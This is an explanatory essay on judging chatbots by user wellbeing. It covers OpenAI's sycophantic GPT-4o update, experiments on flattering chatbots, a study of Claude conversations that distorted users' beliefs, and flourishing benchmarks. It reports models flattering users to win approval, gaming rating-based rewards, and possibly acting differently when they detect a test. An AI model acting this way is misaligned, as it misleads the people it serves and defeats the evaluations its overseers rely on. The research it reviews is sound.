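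The following month, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. In trials before the release, users had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. The episode is a clear example of Goodhart's law, although the explanation is the company's own diagnosis and doesn't come from an experiment that isolated the effect of each change.

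Experiments give better evidence of what flattery does to users. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. They then gave 1,604 participants flattering or less flattering AI responses to personal conflicts, including some from the participants' own lives. Flattery made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated the flattering responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

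Ruan and colleagues describe a longer 2026 experiment in which Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. People assigned to the more flattering chatbots ended up less satisfied with their in-person social contact and were more likely to return to the chatbot. A company that counted return visits would have judged the more flattering version a success. But neither experiment shows that flattery lowers overall life satisfaction.

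Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in ordinary use. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using software that summarizes conversations so that researchers don't have to read them. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest from none to severe on three risks: that Claude would distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgements for her, or take over her personal decisions and actions.

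Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would still be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

In a separate collection of conversations that users had chosen to rate, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model trained to predict which answers people would find helpful, honest and harmless. It sometimes scored answers higher when they were more likely to weaken a user's autonomy, so training on its predictions would not reliably have prevented such answers.

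These results are less certain than the size of the sample suggests. People who rate a conversation may differ from those who don't. The automatic grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a scale with only four levels, that allows many disagreements between "mild" and "moderate". The grades also measured the risk of harm, not whether harm occurred. The researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent, though people who regret something later may never tell the chatbot.

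### Which objections have evidence behind them

Ruan and colleagues compare their proposal with government use of WELLBYs, and the Oxford Internet Institute proposes a happiness policy outright. Laukkonen and colleagues take their warnings about paternalism from political philosophy. The benchmarks and the study of Claude concern models and their users, so criticisms of happiness policy apply to them only by analogy, except where there is separate evidence.

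There is only a little evidence about adapted wants. Laukkonen and colleagues cite Sen when they argue that people's preferences depend on their circumstances and so can't be the only guide for AI. If Meena, who left school at nine, tells a chatbot that she is content, a system rewarded for her contentment has no incentive to tell her that she could still learn to read. Nobody has shown that chatbots keep deprived people's aspirations low. The three-week experiment instead suggests that company that always agrees may make people less satisfied with friends who sometimes disagree.

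Huxley's induced contentment is also only an analogy so far. In the conversations with Claude, most users who had adopted distorted beliefs went on believing them, and some thanked the chatbot for opening their eyes, so a system can win approval while leaving people badly wrong about their lives. But some of these users believed that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, so they were hardly content.

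The objection about neutrality has direct support. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, scored 20 models on a revised set of 807 questions, first by Gloo's general standard and then by a Christian one. The average score fell from 78 to 61, with a drop from 80 to 75 on health and from 79 to 48 on faith. For example, the general standard favors advice to forgive a friend because letting go of resentment helps you heal. The Christian standard marks this advice down for treating forgiveness as a way of coping instead of a duty to God.

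The lower scores show that a model's flourishing score depends heavily on whose idea of flourishing the grader applies. They don't prove Skytland and colleagues' conclusion that the models have a secular outlook of their own, because any answer without references to Scripture will score lower under a standard that rewards them. The general standard isn't neutral either, since it treats faith as part of everyone's flourishing.

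Paternalism is harder to assess because users often ask for guidance. People asked Claude whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner loved them and what to write to their partner. Some sent the message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Refusing to write the messages would have spared them this regret, but it would also have frustrated people who had thought the matter over and only wanted help with the wording. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else isn't always a loss of autonomy. Their study shows that some people regret relying on AI, but it doesn't measure how many users would want it to hold back.

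The evidence is strongest for gaming. The GPT-4o update shows that training a model to win approval can make it worse without anyone intending it. Companies could also game the benchmarks deliberately. If a company trained o3 to handle faith better in its advice on other subjects, and raised its score for this from 25 to 80, its overall score would rise from 72 to about 76. Changing the test can raise scores even more. Five models appear in both sets of Gloo's general results, and each scored 12 to 15 points higher after Gloo revised the questions. The revision was meant to correct faults in the test, but anyone who compared the two scores would think the models had improved.

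### Where the comparison with governments weakens

When a ministry builds a park, a statistics office later asks people how satisfied they are. A chatbot trained on user ratings, by contrast, talks directly to the people who rate it, so one conversation can affect both a person's life and her rating. If compliments earn a thumbs-up more reliably than good advice does, training will make compliments more common, even if nobody designed the chatbot to game its ratings.

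A chatbot also adjusts to each user, whereas a government that rewords its questionnaire changes it for everyone, which gives critics a chance to notice. An AI system could learn to reassure Anna and to share Ben's anger at his boss, and neither would show in the average rating. It can also do this quickly. Three weeks were enough to change how satisfied people were with their social lives, while a national survey's annual estimates appear months later.

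In other respects AI is less worrying than a government. A company can't tax its users or send them to prison, and they can switch to a competitor much more easily than citizens can leave a country. Being able to leave protects people who are bored or annoyed by a chatbot, but it does little for those who are flattered by it, who are the most likely to come back, or those who feel they can't get through the day without it.

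Developers can also test a model before release in ways that governments can't test a policy. They can put the same question to two versions a thousand times, and they can withdraw a bad update within days, whereas a government can't restore a year of school that pupils have lost. But the test has to resemble real use. The simulated conversations in ImpactBench last six turns, while many of the worst conversations with Claude went on for dozens of exchanges, and users' beliefs often became more distorted as those conversations continued. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test.

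### Safeguards that carry over

Independent measurement matters even more for AI than for governments, because the system is present when the user gives her rating. An outside organisation should ask people about their lives without mentioning the chatbot, and the developer shouldn't use the answers as a training reward. Ruan and colleagues want trials that compare people who use AI with people who don't, since comparing two chatbots can't show whether either does any good.

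Large companies could run very precise trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups, researchers need roughly

16 × σ² ÷ d² people in each group

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. For life satisfaction, σ is around 2, so detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 25,600 people in each group. Few councils could manage that, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could, provided that enough of them answered.

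Measuring outcomes later would reveal some of what a thumbs-up misses. A week later, someone who sent Claude's message to her partner could say whether she was glad she had. Asking later doesn't help with users who still believe a falsehood, so evaluators would also need to check facts, such as whether people had lost money or stopped seeing their friends. Waiting is also slow. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest early signs of long-term flourishing, such as whether a user can soon do a task without help. Once developers train models on those signs, however, the signs become targets too. Developers could more safely use them to decide whether to release a model, and keep checking them against how people are doing a year later.

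Using several measures helps only if a gain on one can't make up for a loss on another. Gloo's geometric mean barely prevents such trade-offs, and the formula for R doesn't prevent them at all. A developer could instead set limits, such as refusing to release a version that makes users lonelier, however much users like it.

Letting people control the goal is a more promising safeguard for AI than for governments, because a government has to choose one policy for the whole country, while an AI system can pursue different goals for different people. Ruth could tell it that she wants to keep caring for her mother, and it could help her do so even if moving her mother to a care home would raise Ruth's score more. Laukkonen and colleagues also want many institutions and communities to oversee such systems, so that no single company decides what flourishing means.

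Users' choices can still go wrong if the system influences them. A chatbot that gains from long conversations might encourage a user to choose companionship as a goal. Most people will probably never change the default goal, so whoever sets it will decide for them. Developers could reduce both problems by having users choose their goals on a separate, plainly worded page and asking them to choose again every few months.
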